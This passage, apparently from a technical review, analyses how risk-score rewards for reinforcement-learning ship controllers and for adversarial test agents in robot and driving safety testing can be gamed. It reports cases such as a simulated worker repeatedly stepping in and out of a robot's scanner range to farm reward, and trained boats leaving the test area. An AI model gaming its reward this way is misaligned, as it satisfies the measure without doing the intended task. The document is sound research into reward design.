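| Crossing ahead | supply ship (Meyer and colleagues) | safe, but against the usual preference in the rules |
| Getting lost after an encounter | the same supply ship, narrow channel | did not find her way to the goal |
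| Approaching ships for too small a penalty | early supply ship (Larsen and colleagues) | designers changed the index |
| Endless circling, stopping for good or shadowing a ship | none in these studies | derived from formulas, or given as a warning |

The maritime evidence for reward hacking is therefore thin. The formulas have gaps, which anyone can check with a calculator. But only the last observed behaviour, in the early supply ship, clearly involves a penalty too low for the danger, and the researchers describe it in a few sentences without measurements. The other behaviours mostly take extra time or slightly break a rule, and each has at least one explanation other than a fault in the risk index.

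The lack of reported accidents isn't very reassuring either. All of these ships sailed in simulators, and the tanker's published manoeuvres come from a single trained agent. Designers usually watch their agents, change the reward when they see something they dislike, and publish the version that works. If an agent had learned to shadow other ships, they would probably have added a penalty for it before publishing.

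## Thresholds, running totals and early endings

A risk score can be reasonable at every moment of an encounter and still make a poor reward. The cause may be a sharp threshold, the way the program adds up the scores, or a rule that lets the agent avoid further penalties by ending the episode. Most of the exploits below are derived rather than observed. The main exception is a 2025 experiment in which some trained boats left the test area instead of reaching their goal.

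### Limits that an agent can skirt

In *A Comparative Study of Reinforcement Learning-based Collision Avoidance*, Zhao, Yu and Fu used an all-or-nothing risk penalty to train an agent that steers a simulated 330-metre tanker. The agent loses 0.125 points at each ten-second step if DCPA is below 200 metres and the target ship is within 900 metres. Otherwise it loses nothing. Passing at 201 metres, less than the tanker's own length, therefore carries no more risk penalty than passing two miles away. The agent also earns points for staying near its route, so it scores best by passing just outside the limit.

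The 900-metre limit also makes the penalty start late. The tanker covers 1.75 kilometres in about 350 seconds, or 5 metres per second. If it meets a ship of the same speed head-on, the penalty starts 90 seconds before the collision and adds up to about 1.1 points, compared with 10 for the collision.

In tests, agents with this penalty and a reward for staying near the route avoided collisions in 92 percent of crossings, 87 percent of head-on meetings and 94 percent of overtakings. Agents with neither avoided them in 88, 91 and 95 percent. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues don't report passing distances, so we can't tell whether any ship passed just outside the 200-metre limit.

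Waltz and Okhrin's penalty falls with distance but also jumps at the edge of the ship domain. The next table gives the weighted penalty when the distance part of their index is the larger one.

| Target ship's position | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| just inside the domain | 2.93 |
| just outside | 0.29 |
| 100 metres outside | 0.28 |
| 1 nautical mile outside | 0.13 |
| 2 nautical miles outside | 0.06 |

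Crossing the edge outwards saves 2.63 points per step, while the next two miles save only 0.24. Beyond the edge, an extra 100 metres saves about as much as the tanker loses by pointing 7 degrees away from its goal. The target ships in training hold their courses exactly, so an agent could run along the edge with little risk of crossing it by accident. At sea, position reports can be late or wrong, so the agent would need a safety margin that it did not learn to keep in training.

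The danger of skirting a limit depends on where the designer sets it. A ship that skirts a 960-metre limit is probably safe, but a 330-metre tanker that skirts a 200-metre limit may not be. Waltz and Okhrin don't report that their agent skirted the limit.

Their penalty is flat inside the domain, so it depends on how long the target ship stays there and doesn't distinguish a near miss from a collision. Suppose two of these tankers meet head-on and neither turns. If the target ship passes straight through the own ship's position, it spends 86 seconds in the domain and the penalty is 84 points. If it passes 300 metres to starboard, with clear water between the hulls, the penalty is still 80 points. An agent that could no longer keep a ship out of its domain would have very little reason to prefer the miss. The trained tanker never faced this choice in the published tests because it kept every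 target ship out.

### Encounter types that switch off

When another ship crosses from starboard, the tanker's penalty for port turns applies only while the two ships' headings differ by at least 67.5 degrees. In the first example, the headings differ by 90 degrees, so once the own ship has turned more than 22.5 degrees to port, the program stops treating the encounter as a crossing and the penalty ends.

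At 0.23 degrees per second, the rate the program uses to scale the tanker's turns, the penalty for those 22.5 degrees is about 11 points. The penalty for a full 90-degree turn to port would be 43 points if it kept growing, but the limit holds it to 11. The agent would still be penalized for pointing away from its goal. This exploit is derived rather than observed, and the trained tanker correctly turned to starboard for such ships.

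A narrow gap also separates the head-on and crossing types. If two ships of equal speed are on a collision course and their headings are 5 to 10 degrees off exactly opposite, a target ship on the starboard side is 2.5 to 5 degrees off the bow. The encounter then meets neither the heading test for head-on nor the bearing test for crossing, so the agent gets no penalty for turning to port. But a port turn of at most 2.5 degrees is enough to move the target ship far enough off the bow to count as a crossing, so the agent gains almost nothing from this gap.

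The comfort penalty, which stops once a target ship's risk exceeds 0.2, can make a higher risk score preferable. A tanker that moves its rudder at every step loses more reward at a risk of 0.19 than at 0.21. The risk has to fall to 0.08 before the tanker does better than it would at just over 0.2. The agent can avoid the problem by steering less, which is what the designers wanted.

### Kearon's weights as a reward

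In Kearon's index, a low score means danger. The index halves the TCPA of a ship to starboard before squaring it, so the score jumps at the bow. All six scores that Xu and colleagues calculate fit the formula they report.

A target ship on a collision course 12 minutes away scores 36 if it is one degree to starboard of the own ship's bow and 144 if it is one degree to port. The own ship can therefore quadruple the score by turning 2 degrees to starboard, which moves the target from one side of the bow to the other. It would have to pass 2.1 miles from the target to gain as much from passing distance alone. The turn is in the right direction, but 2 degrees is far too small to satisfy Rule 8.

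The index also has no upper limit, so it has the opposite fault to Zhao and colleagues' penalty. Raising DCPA from zero to 1 mile adds 25 points, but from 5 to 6 miles adds 275. An agent rewarded with the raw score would gain most by moving further from ships it would already pass safely. None of the trained ships described so far used Kearon's index, and Kearon presented it for ranking encounters, where these gains don't matter.

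### Investors with a limit on losses

A result from finance shows more rigorously how a threshold can make the worst outcomes worse. Value-at-risk is the loss that an investor will exceed with only a given probability, such as 1 percent, over a given period. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what a rational investor does under such a limit. The investor chooses investments to maximise expected utility, but has to keep the probability of ending below some floor at or under α:

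$$P(W_T \ge W_{\text{floor}}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here *W*T is the investor's wealth at the end of the period. When the limit affects the investor's choice, the best plan divides the possible outcomes into three groups. In good markets, wealth rises and falls much as it would without the limit. In moderately bad markets, the investor buys enough protection to end exactly at the floor. In the worst markets, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor buys no protection, because these markets are the most expensive to insure against and a ruinous breach counts the same as a small one under the limit.

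In one of Basak and Shapiro's examples, an investor starts with 1 and is allowed a 1 percent chance of having less than 0.9 after a year. By their formulas, an investor without this limit would end below 0.9 in about 28 percent of cases. But in the worst 1 percent of cases, the investor with the limit ends up with about 11 percent less than the one without it, and never has more than 0.40.

The division into three groups holds for a wide range of preferences. Basak and Shapiro use narrower assumptions to prove that the limit does not reduce expected extreme losses. The assumptions include a constant interest rate and an investor whose attitude to risk does not change with wealth.

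A designer who limits how often a ship enters another's domain but not how deeply could create the same incentive. The agent might save its permitted intrusions for the encounters where keeping clear would lose it the most reward, and then intrude further than it otherwise would. This is only an analogy, because the ship rewards use penalties instead of a fixed probability, and nobody has tested it on a trained ship. Basak and Shapiro's remedy is to limit the expected size of the losses. With that limit, their investor loses less in the worst markets than one with no limit. The equivalent for a ship is a penalty that grows with the depth of the intrusion, like Yoshioka and Hashimoto's.

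### Adding up risk over time

Because the return adds up the penalties from every step, a long period of mild risk can bring a larger total penalty than a short period of severe risk. The table compares two cases, using the tanker's three-second steps and leaving out the discount and the weights.

| | Long and mild | Short and severe |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 30 minutes (600 steps) | 2 minutes (40 steps) |
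| Risk score | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| Sum of the scores | 24 | 36 |
| Sum of their square roots | 120 | 38 |

If the program adds the plain scores, the severe case gets the larger total penalty. Waltz and Okhrin's square root reverses the order and makes the mild case's penalty three times as large as the severe one's. This is a side effect of raising low scores more than high ones. Their discount factor reduces the 120 to about 90, which leaves the order unchanged.

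The large penalty inside the domain limits this problem. Twelve steps there, or 36 seconds, also add up to a penalty of 120. The agent therefore has a strong reason not to escape a long mild risk by letting a ship into its domain, but less reason to avoid a close pass just outside it.

A score based on the closest point of approach forecasts a single event, so adding up the scores from every step counts that event repeatedly. If a ship stays on a collision course for 12 minutes, the tanker's reward counts the same predicted collision 240 times. Adding would make sense if each score gave the chance of a collision during that step, since twice the time would then mean about twice the chance. Using only the highest score of the encounter would avoid the repeated counting, but once the peak had passed, the agent would gain nothing by moving away.

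The total also depends on speed. Suppose two ships pass each other in straight lines, and the penalty depends only on the distance between them. Doubling their relative speed halves the time they spend at each distance, which halves the total penalty. In another derived exploit, an agent that controls its engine could lower its penalty by speeding past, although this leaves both crews less time to correct a mistake.

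### Adding up risk over ships

The supply ship's reward and the tanker's reward both add up the penalties for all target ships. The next table compares this sum with other ways of combining the tanker's scores. The last column gives the chance of at least one collision, assuming each score is an independent probability of collision.

| Target ships | Sum of square roots | Sum of scores | Largest score | Chance of at least one |
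|---|---|---|---|---|
| one at 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| three at 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| two at 0.8 | 1.79 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

The tanker's formula penalises three ships at a risk of 0.1 slightly more than one at 0.8, so an agent could gain by turning away from three distant ships and towards a single close one. Penalising only the largest score would remove that incentive, but a second ship at 0.8 would then add no penalty, and the agent would have no reason to avoid it until it became the greatest threat.

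The last column gives the most sensible order, but the scores aren't really probabilities, and the dangers aren't independent. Huang and van Gelder's count of remaining manoeuvres accounts directly for overlap between dangers. The trained tanker passed safely in all the multi-ship Imazu problems, so the sum did not stop it from learning to handle groups of up to three ships.

### When quitting costs less than continuing

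An agent that loses points at every step can stop its losses by ending the episode. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning programs, includes a simple version of this problem. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. It should keep alternating if it earns 1 point per step, and end the episode at once if it loses 1 point per step. The test is meant to catch programs that are biased toward long or short episodes regardless of the task.

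Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general result about an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to end its existence. If they are always negative, it seeks such an action, because an ending has a value of zero. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour, although it makes no difference when the agent can't affect how long the episode lasts.

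Ship designers usually add a penalty for failure to prevent this. Let *p* be the penalty per step, *F* the penalty for failing and *E* the reward for arriving in *n* steps. An agent that quits immediately gets −*F*. One that continues gets

$$-p\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n E$$

The fraction is the discounted number of steps. Quitting gives the higher return when

$$p > \frac{(1-\gamma)(F+\gamma^n E)}{1-\gamma^n}$$

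With a discount factor of 0.99, and 20 points each for *F* and *E*, the break-even penalties are as follows.

| Steps to the goal | Quitting pays if the penalty per step is above |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 0.22 |

A long voyage makes quitting more attractive because the penalties add up while the discount shrinks the reward for arriving. On a 200-step voyage, the 20 points for reaching the goal are worth only 2.7 at the start. The discount also shrinks the penalty for failing if the agent needs time to reach a place where it can fail, so a failure 50 steps away subtracts 12 points instead of 20.

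The tanker's reward would be dangerous if a collision ended the episode, because the agent would often lose fewer points by colliding than by continuing. It loses 2.93 points for one step inside the domain. It loses 0.0074 points per step for pointing 4 degrees away from its goal, which adds up to the same amount over 500 remaining steps with a discount factor of 0.999.

Waltz and Okhrin's episodes continue after a collision, so the agent can't stop its losses by colliding. Only reaching the goal ends an episode before the time limit, which gives the agent an incentive to get there. They chose to continue episodes after collisions for a different reason, but anyone who copies their reward should copy this rule too.

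Positive rewards can instead encourage an agent to delay. Zhao and colleagues' tanker could earn up to 0.25 points per step for staying near the route and following its direction. In crossings and overtakings, which took about 350 seconds, agents with these step rewards were 3 to 4 seconds slower than agents without them. In head-on meetings they were about a second faster. These differences are too small to count as an exploit, and the agents had little opportunity to delay because they controlled only the rudder.

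### Boats that left the test area

*Navigating the Trade-Offs* (2025), from RWTH Aachen University, is the closest thing to an experiment on these incentives. The researchers trained a simulated boat about 5 metres long, which controlled its own thrust, and varied the weights of two terms in its reward. The boat earned points for moving toward the goal and lost points for being near obstacles, with the penalties for all obstacles added together. It gained 20 points for reaching the goal and lost 20 for colliding or leaving the area, but running out of time carried no penalty.

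In the simplest test, the boat had to cross a circle 120 metres wide with one to three buoys in the way. The permitted area reached 40 metres beyond the circle, and an episode lasted up to 300 steps. The researchers tested each trained agent in 200 episodes.

| Obstacle weight | Course weight | Reached goal | Ran out of time | Left area | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
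| 0.1 | 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 86.5% | 8% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.025 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 30.5% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.025 | 51% | 44.5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 22% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 89% | 10.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

One agent with the heaviest obstacle weight never hit anything, but it reached its goal in only 22 percent of episodes and left the area in the other 78 percent. The agent in the table with the same course weight and the lightest obstacle weight always reached its goal. That is a fairer comparison than the one in the paper's summary, which contrasts the 22 percent with success rates above 98 percent for balanced weights. Those rates come from a different test, with moving ships and a larger area.

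The weights don't fully explain the failures, which follow no steady pattern as the course weight rises. The results appear to come from one trained agent per combination, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

The boat's discount factor was 0.99, so the break-even table applies. At an obstacle weight of 5, each buoy can subtract up to about 5 points per step, and quitting can earn more reward than continuing even if the boat is only close enough to lose a small fraction of that. At the lowest weight, 0.1, the penalty is too small to make quitting worthwhile, which fits the finding that no agent with that weight left the area.

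But the boat lost 20 points by leaving the area, and it could have lost almost none by waiting at the edge until time ran out. The edge was at least 70 metres from every buoy, where the proximity penalty should be close to zero. The agents that ran out of time in 44.5 and 30.5 percent of episodes may have learned a similar strategy. The agent that left in 78 percent of episodes would have earned more reward by waiting, so deliberate quitting is not a convincing explanation.

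The researchers blame excessive evasive manoeuvres, which is a more likely explanation. A boat that swings wide around the buoys may cross the boundary before it can turn back. The agent may also have learned early in training that leaving brought a smaller penalty than passing the buoys, and never learned that waiting brought an even smaller one.

The other tests suggest that fixed obstacles were part of the problem. With one moving ship and no buoys, the same weights gave a success rate of 99.5 percent in an area of the same size. The ship moved away by itself, so the boat could reach its goal without staying near an obstacle for long.

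In the third test, which had one buoy, two moving ships and a permitted area 280 metres in radius, every agent trained in calm conditions reached its goal in at least 93 percent of episodes. In this test, a heavy obstacle weight made the agent safer but slower. With the lightest course weight, raising the obstacle weight from 0.1 to 5 increased the average closest distance in successful episodes from 23 to 44 metres and cut the average speed towards the goal from 1.40 to 0.67 metres per second. The agent with an obstacle weight of 5 had no collisions.

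The researchers kept the rewards for arriving and failing at 20 points, so they could not test whether boats left to escape the obstacle penalty. Training the same agents with a larger penalty for leaving, and separately with a penalty for running out of time, would help show whether the agents had learned to quit or wait, or had steered poorly.

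## Test agents rewarded for raising the risk score

Engineers also train agents to raise a risk score rather than lower it, hoping to find situations in which a ship, car or robot fails. If an agent finds a way to score well without causing failures, nobody gets hurt, but the engineers may approve a system whose faults the agent never uncovered. Reward hacking has been observed more clearly in these agents than in trained ships.

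### How an adversary searches for failures

The system under test is the controller that engineers want to check. The adversary is a learning agent that controls something around that system, such as a pedestrian, another vehicle or the weather. A risk metric scores how dangerous each moment is, and the adversary's reward depends on that score. A separate safety specification defines which outcomes count as failures. The specification alone would give the adversary too little to learn from, just as a reward that depends only on collisions gives a ship agent too little.

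One established method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with this reward:

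$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out} \\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here *d* is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and *M* is larger when the pedestrians' movements and the sensor errors are more unusual. No term is positive and the distance counts only once, so the adversary can't accumulate reward by staying near the car. Other designers reward closeness at every step, which guides the adversary sooner but lets it accumulate reward this way.

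*Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (2021) tests driving models against an adversary whose reward rises as the gap between vehicles shrinks. The testing framework had already exposed over 11,000 collisions. Two of the models stayed at a safe distance from the adversary, and the paper concludes that they can be considered safe even in critical situations. That conclusion depends on how well the adversary searched, since a weak one can make an unsafe system look safe.

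### The worker who kept stepping back

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) tested the controller of a mobile robot that carries parts around a factory. Ceiling cameras track the robot and the workers, and the controller predicts where the workers will go and plans around them. As a backup, laser scanners stop the robot when something enters the area they cover. In simulation, the adversary was a worker who could walk at up to 1.5 metres per second and turn at up to 90 degrees per second.

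The safety specification counted every collision as a failure, with two exceptions. The worker could walk into a stationary robot or run into a moving one from behind, since neither shows a fault in the robot. The risk metric was

$$\text{risk} = \begin{cases} 100\left(1+\dfrac{v_H\,v_R}{v_{H,\max}\,v_{R,\max}}\right) & \text{in a collision} \\ e^{-d} & \text{without contact, while the robot is moving} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

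where *v*H and *v*R are the speeds of the worker and the robot, and *d* is the distance between them. A collision scores between 100 and 200, and a near miss scores at most 1. A worker standing next to a stopped robot scores nothing.

The researchers compared two rewards. The accumulated reward gave the agent the risk score at every step, while the maximum reward gave it only the episode's highest score, at the end. They also tried random walks, with a rule that kept the worker from bumping into walls. The robot and worker started on crossing paths, head-on, or with the robot behind. The scanner had a range of 1.25 metres or 2 metres, or was switched off. The researchers ran each combination of method, starting position and scanner setting three times, for a total of 81 test runs. Each run had up to 20,000 episodes, which ended when the robot arrived, when a failure occurred or after 30 seconds.

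With the accumulated reward, the worker often learned to walk in front of the robot until the scanner stopped it, and then step back out of the scanner's range. The robot started moving again, and the worker went back in, repeating this until time ran out. The worker had to step back because closeness only counted while the robot was moving.

A successful collision would give the worker far more reward than staying near the robot, but attempts often fail because the controller steers away and the scanner stops the robot. At 1.25 metres from a moving robot, the worker gets 0.29 points per step, so matching even the slowest collision would take about 350 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, staying at that distance forever would be worth only 29 points. That could still be worth more than attempting a collision if fewer than about one attempt in seven succeeded. The worker's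 behaviour was observed, but this explanation is derived from the formula.

Another gap in the printed formula is that it gives at least 100 points for any contact, even with a stationary robot. The specification doesn't count that contact as a failure, so the episode continues, and a worker could collect 100 points at every step by leaning against the stopped robot. Huck and colleagues don't report this behavior, so their program probably left those collisions out of the reward, and anyone who reuses the formula should do the same.

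The tests also exposed a real fault, a gap between the areas covered by the robot's laser scanners. In one collision, the worker had learned to reach the robot through that gap.

### A stopping rule and a different reward

In some cases, the worker's stepping in and out of the scanner's range stalled the simulations completely. Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended an episode if the worker stayed within range for a long time without causing a collision. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it, perhaps because the worker could earn the reward through many short visits.

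*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment allows something it shouldn't. It recommends changing whichever is at fault. Huck and colleagues name much the same two causes, but their stopping rule changed the environment although the fault was in the reward.

The maximum reward removed the incentive, because a second near miss adds nothing unless it is closer than the first. The researchers found no reward hacking in those runs. The agent with the maximum reward caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, compared with 19 for the accumulated reward. (The 27 are probably the nine combinations of start and scanner, with each repeat counted separately.) Under a maximum reward, a ship gains nothing by moving away once the danger has peaked, but this doesn't matter in a test that ends with the first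 failure.

The runs also became shorter. The next table averages the published times over the three starting positions.

| Scanner range | Accumulated reward (hours) | Maximum reward (hours) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| no scanner | 55 | 41 | 25% |
| 1.25 metres | 66 | 37 | 43% |
| 2 metres | 49 | 25 | 50% |

Huck and colleagues take the shorter times as confirmation that the hacking had stopped. The times fell more with a scanner, which fits this explanation. But without a scanner the worker couldn't trigger any emergency stops, and the accumulated reward still made the runs a third longer. The worker may instead have lingered near the moving robot in those runs.

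The new reward hardly increased the variety of collisions. The researchers sorted collisions into nine types by features such as direction and speed, or eight types without a scanner. Counting the types separately for each of the nine combinations, an agent could find at most 78. Agents given the maximum reward found 62, those given the accumulated reward found 61, and those walking randomly found 59. An engineer who wants to know every way the robot can fail would gain little from either reward, though finding more collisions of each type makes a test less likely to miss a type. The study covers a single robot and controller, and Huck and colleagues don't claim their findings hold generally.

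### Closer cars and fewer crashes

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, saw a related failure in a simulated town. Their adversary controlled a pedestrian, the weather and the car in front of the self-driving car. It received a reward of 1 divided by the distance between the two cars at every step, and 1,000,000 points for a collision. The researchers compared it with random actions, running each method for 20 four-hour sessions on each of three routes.

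On the straight route and the right turn, the trained adversary caused about twice as many collisions as random actions. On the left turn, it caused significantly fewer, even though it brought the cars closer together as training went on. It had learned to steer back towards the car behind. On the right turn, this manoeuvre ran the front car into roadside obstacles, where its tail blocked the lane and the self-driving car hit it. The same manoeuvre rarely led to a crash on the left turn.

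The reward for a collision was 10,000 times the largest reward for closeness, so raising it further would probably not have helped. The adversary encountered few collisions, and the researchers conclude that it couldn't learn within the four hours of training to give up immediate reward for a later crash. More training might have solved the problem, but test engineers also have limited time.

The same study shows how much test results depend on the safety specification. An earlier team had reported that their learning method beat random testing. Giamattei and colleagues found that the program had evaluated the random tests by distance alone, and often missed contacts that the simulator's collision sensors registered. Measured by distance, random testing never hit the car in front on the left-turn route. With the sensors switched on, it averaged 9.2 such collisions per session, compared with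 9.6 for the earlier team's method, and the two methods performed about equally well across all the requirements.

### A time-to-collision without directions

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed its motion. Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, used it to test Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Their adversary received 100 points for a collision and otherwise 1/TTC, with

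$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{distance}}{|s_1 - s_2|}$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the speeds of the two cars. The denominator is the difference between two speedometer readings, so it leaves out the directions in which the cars are moving. If the cars are on a collision course and their directions differ by an angle φ, the gap between them actually closes at

$$v_R = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,s_1 s_2\cos\varphi}$$

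This equals the difference in speeds only when φ is zero, with one car following the other. In every crossing, the formula overestimates the time left and gives too small a reward. When the speeds are equal, the reward is zero at any angle.

| Situation | Distance (metres) | Actual TTC (seconds) | Correct 1/TTC | Reward by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s behind a car at 5 m/s | 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
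| Right-angle crossing, 15 and 5 m/s | 31.6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Right-angle crossing, both 10 m/s | 28.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head-on, both 10 m/s | 40 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Driving away from a stopped car at 10 m/s | 10 | none | 0 | 1.0 |

Two cars approaching a crossroads at equal speed therefore score as no risk until they collide, while a car driving away scores as a serious threat. The error matters in this study because the other car started on the far side of a crossroads and drove towards Apollo. An adversary could also earn reward by parking beside Apollo's route. If Apollo passed 2 metres away at 10 metres per second, the adversary would get 5 points per step. This exploit is derived from the formula, and Cho and Behl don't report it.

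In Cho and Behl's first experiment, the adversary controlled the other car, the time of day and the weather. It learned to set the fog to its maximum, so Apollo could no longer read the traffic lights and stopped driving. The cars didn't collide. Cho and Behl reasonably count this as a hazard, since other cars may hit one that stops mid-journey. But once Apollo has stopped, the formula rewards the other car for moving fast nearby in any direction, so the fog may also have been an easy way to collect reward. They don't publish the rewards needed to check this.

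In the second experiment, the adversary could control only the other car's speed along a fixed path, but it could also make the car reverse. The car moved out of Apollo's way, waited until Apollo was right behind it and backed into it. This was a real collision and a useful find. The formula may have encouraged it. If the program counts reversing as a negative speed, the speed difference becomes the sum of the two cars' speeds. The formula would then also reward reversing away from Apollo.

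### Crashes that teach engineers little

An adversary can also cause many collisions without being useful for training. In *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020) trained one car to hit another. The adversary learned to circle in the road at top speed and block the way. Gupta and colleagues note that this produces many hits, but they wanted varied collisions to train the other car. To discourage circling, they penalized the adversary for heavy steering and for straying from its route, and rewarded it for approaching the other car's starting point.

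Other crashes are not the tested car's fault. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the standard stress-testing reward mostly led to such cases, for example a pedestrian who walked into the side of a passing car. They changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken formal rules for safe driving. In most collisions the new adversary found, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the time. In one, a pedestrian walked out in front of the car and sensor errors kept it from stopping, a fault engineers can work on.

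*FREA* (2024) reports that earlier adversaries trained to minimise their distance from the tested car often produced unavoidable collisions. It instead rewards its own adversary for reaching a point on the tested car's route. In all these cases the adversary did what it was rewarded for, but a collision was only a proxy for a fault in the tested system.

### Two hostile ships in a co-simulation

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied adaptive stress testing to ships. A co-simulation joins separate models of the hull, engine, rudder and other parts. Different companies can supply these models without revealing how they work, so the adversary sees only some of what is happening, and the researchers gave it a network with a memory of earlier observations.

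The own ship has a simple collision avoidance system. When it detects a threat, it goes to half throttle and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. It responds to only one target ship at a time, the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{a}{\text{TCPA}} + \frac{b}{\text{DCPA}} + c\times\text{closing speed}$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights. The second term grows without limit as DCPA approaches zero. By the formula, a target ship on an exact collision course several minutes away could outrank one that is about to pass dangerously close, so an adversary with two ships could use one as a decoy. The researchers don't say whether theirs did.

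The adversary steers both target ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each, with a limit of 30 degrees on each change of direction. Its reward has these terms:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The own ship hits a target ship, or stays off its route for too long | 0 |
| The episode ends in any other way | a penalty that grows with the final distance from the own ship |
| A new waypoint | a penalty for a sharp change from the previous direction |
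| A new waypoint, when the target ship can still intercept the own ship | a bonus for heading towards the interception |
| A new waypoint, when it can't | a penalty that grows with the closest distance so far |

The bonus counts most at the start, and the penalty for sharp changes counts more with each waypoint. Under this reward, an adversary would score highest by collecting several bonuses before causing a collision. But an episode has at most ten decisions, so the adversary can't prolong the chase indefinitely as Huck's worker did.

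Averaged over five training runs, the adversary with a memory caused collisions in 67 percent of 100 traffic situations. The same learning method without a memory reached 65 percent, which is too close to show that the memory helped, and another method reached 52 percent. The researchers tested the adversaries on the same 100 situations they had used for training, and didn't compare them with randomly chosen waypoints. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the result came from learning and how much from an avoidance system that can handle only one threat.

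The researchers then made the own ship turn to port instead of starboard. The collision rate of one trained adversary fell from 68 to 19 percent. After ten million more training steps, with each version of the avoidance system used in half the episodes, the rate rose to 55 percent. The adversary had at first mostly learned to exploit the starboard turn, so an engineer who stopped testing at 19 percent might have wrongly concluded that turning to port was much safer.

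Sitorus and colleagues report no reward hacking, but they describe unwanted behaviour in earlier ship tests. In those tests, the adversary controlled the target ship's acceleration directly and could chase the own ship continuously or manoeuvre too aggressively near a collision. The waypoints and the limit on turning are meant to prevent this. The reward also penalises collisions between target ships, and none occurred in the published test results.

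The adversary gets the same reward, zero, for pushing the own ship off its route as for causing a collision, but the published results count only collisions, so they don't show how often it only forced a detour. The paper shows the ships' tracks for only six of the 100 situations. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the own ship could have avoided the collision, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable and therefore uninformative as tests of the own ship.

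## Time-to-collision and driving scores as rewards

There is more research on learned driving than on learned ship handling. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that all use the same driving simulator, CARLA. Driving researchers also share benchmarks that split a driving score into parts, so readers can see which parts improve and which get worse when a planner learns to raise the total.

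### Tailgating at equal speeds

When one car follows another in the same lane, time-to-collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed. If both cars travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and TTC is infinite. A car 15 metres behind another therefore gets the safest possible reading even when both are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). But if the front car brakes to a stop and the follower brakes just as hard after a short delay, the follower travels further by its speed times the delay. With a 15-metre gap, its driver has half a second to react before a collision becomes unavoidable.

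Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to follow another with this TTC term in its reward:

$$F_{\text{TTC}} = \begin{cases} \log(\text{TTC}/7) & \text{if } 0 \le \text{TTC} \le 7 \text{ seconds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 7-second threshold comes from recorded traffic on a motorway near San Francisco, where 10 percent of the TTC values were lower. The penalty grows without limit as TTC approaches zero, but there is no penalty above 7 seconds, however small the gap.

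Under this formula, a car can even approach another without a penalty. If its closing speed is always one seventh of the gap per second, TTC stays at 7 seconds while the gap halves every 4.9 seconds, shrinking from 60 metres to 15 in under ten seconds. This exploit is inferred from the formula, and another term in the reward counteracts it.

That term depends on headway, the time the follower takes to reach the point where the front car is now. Zhu and colleagues fitted a lopsided bell curve to the recorded drivers' headways and used the curve's height at the follower's headway as the reward. The next table gives both terms for two cars at 30 metres per second, ignoring the length of the front car.

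| Headway (seconds) | Gap (metres) | TTC term | Headway term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 1.26 | 38 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 60 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 3.0 | 90 | 0 | 0.09 |

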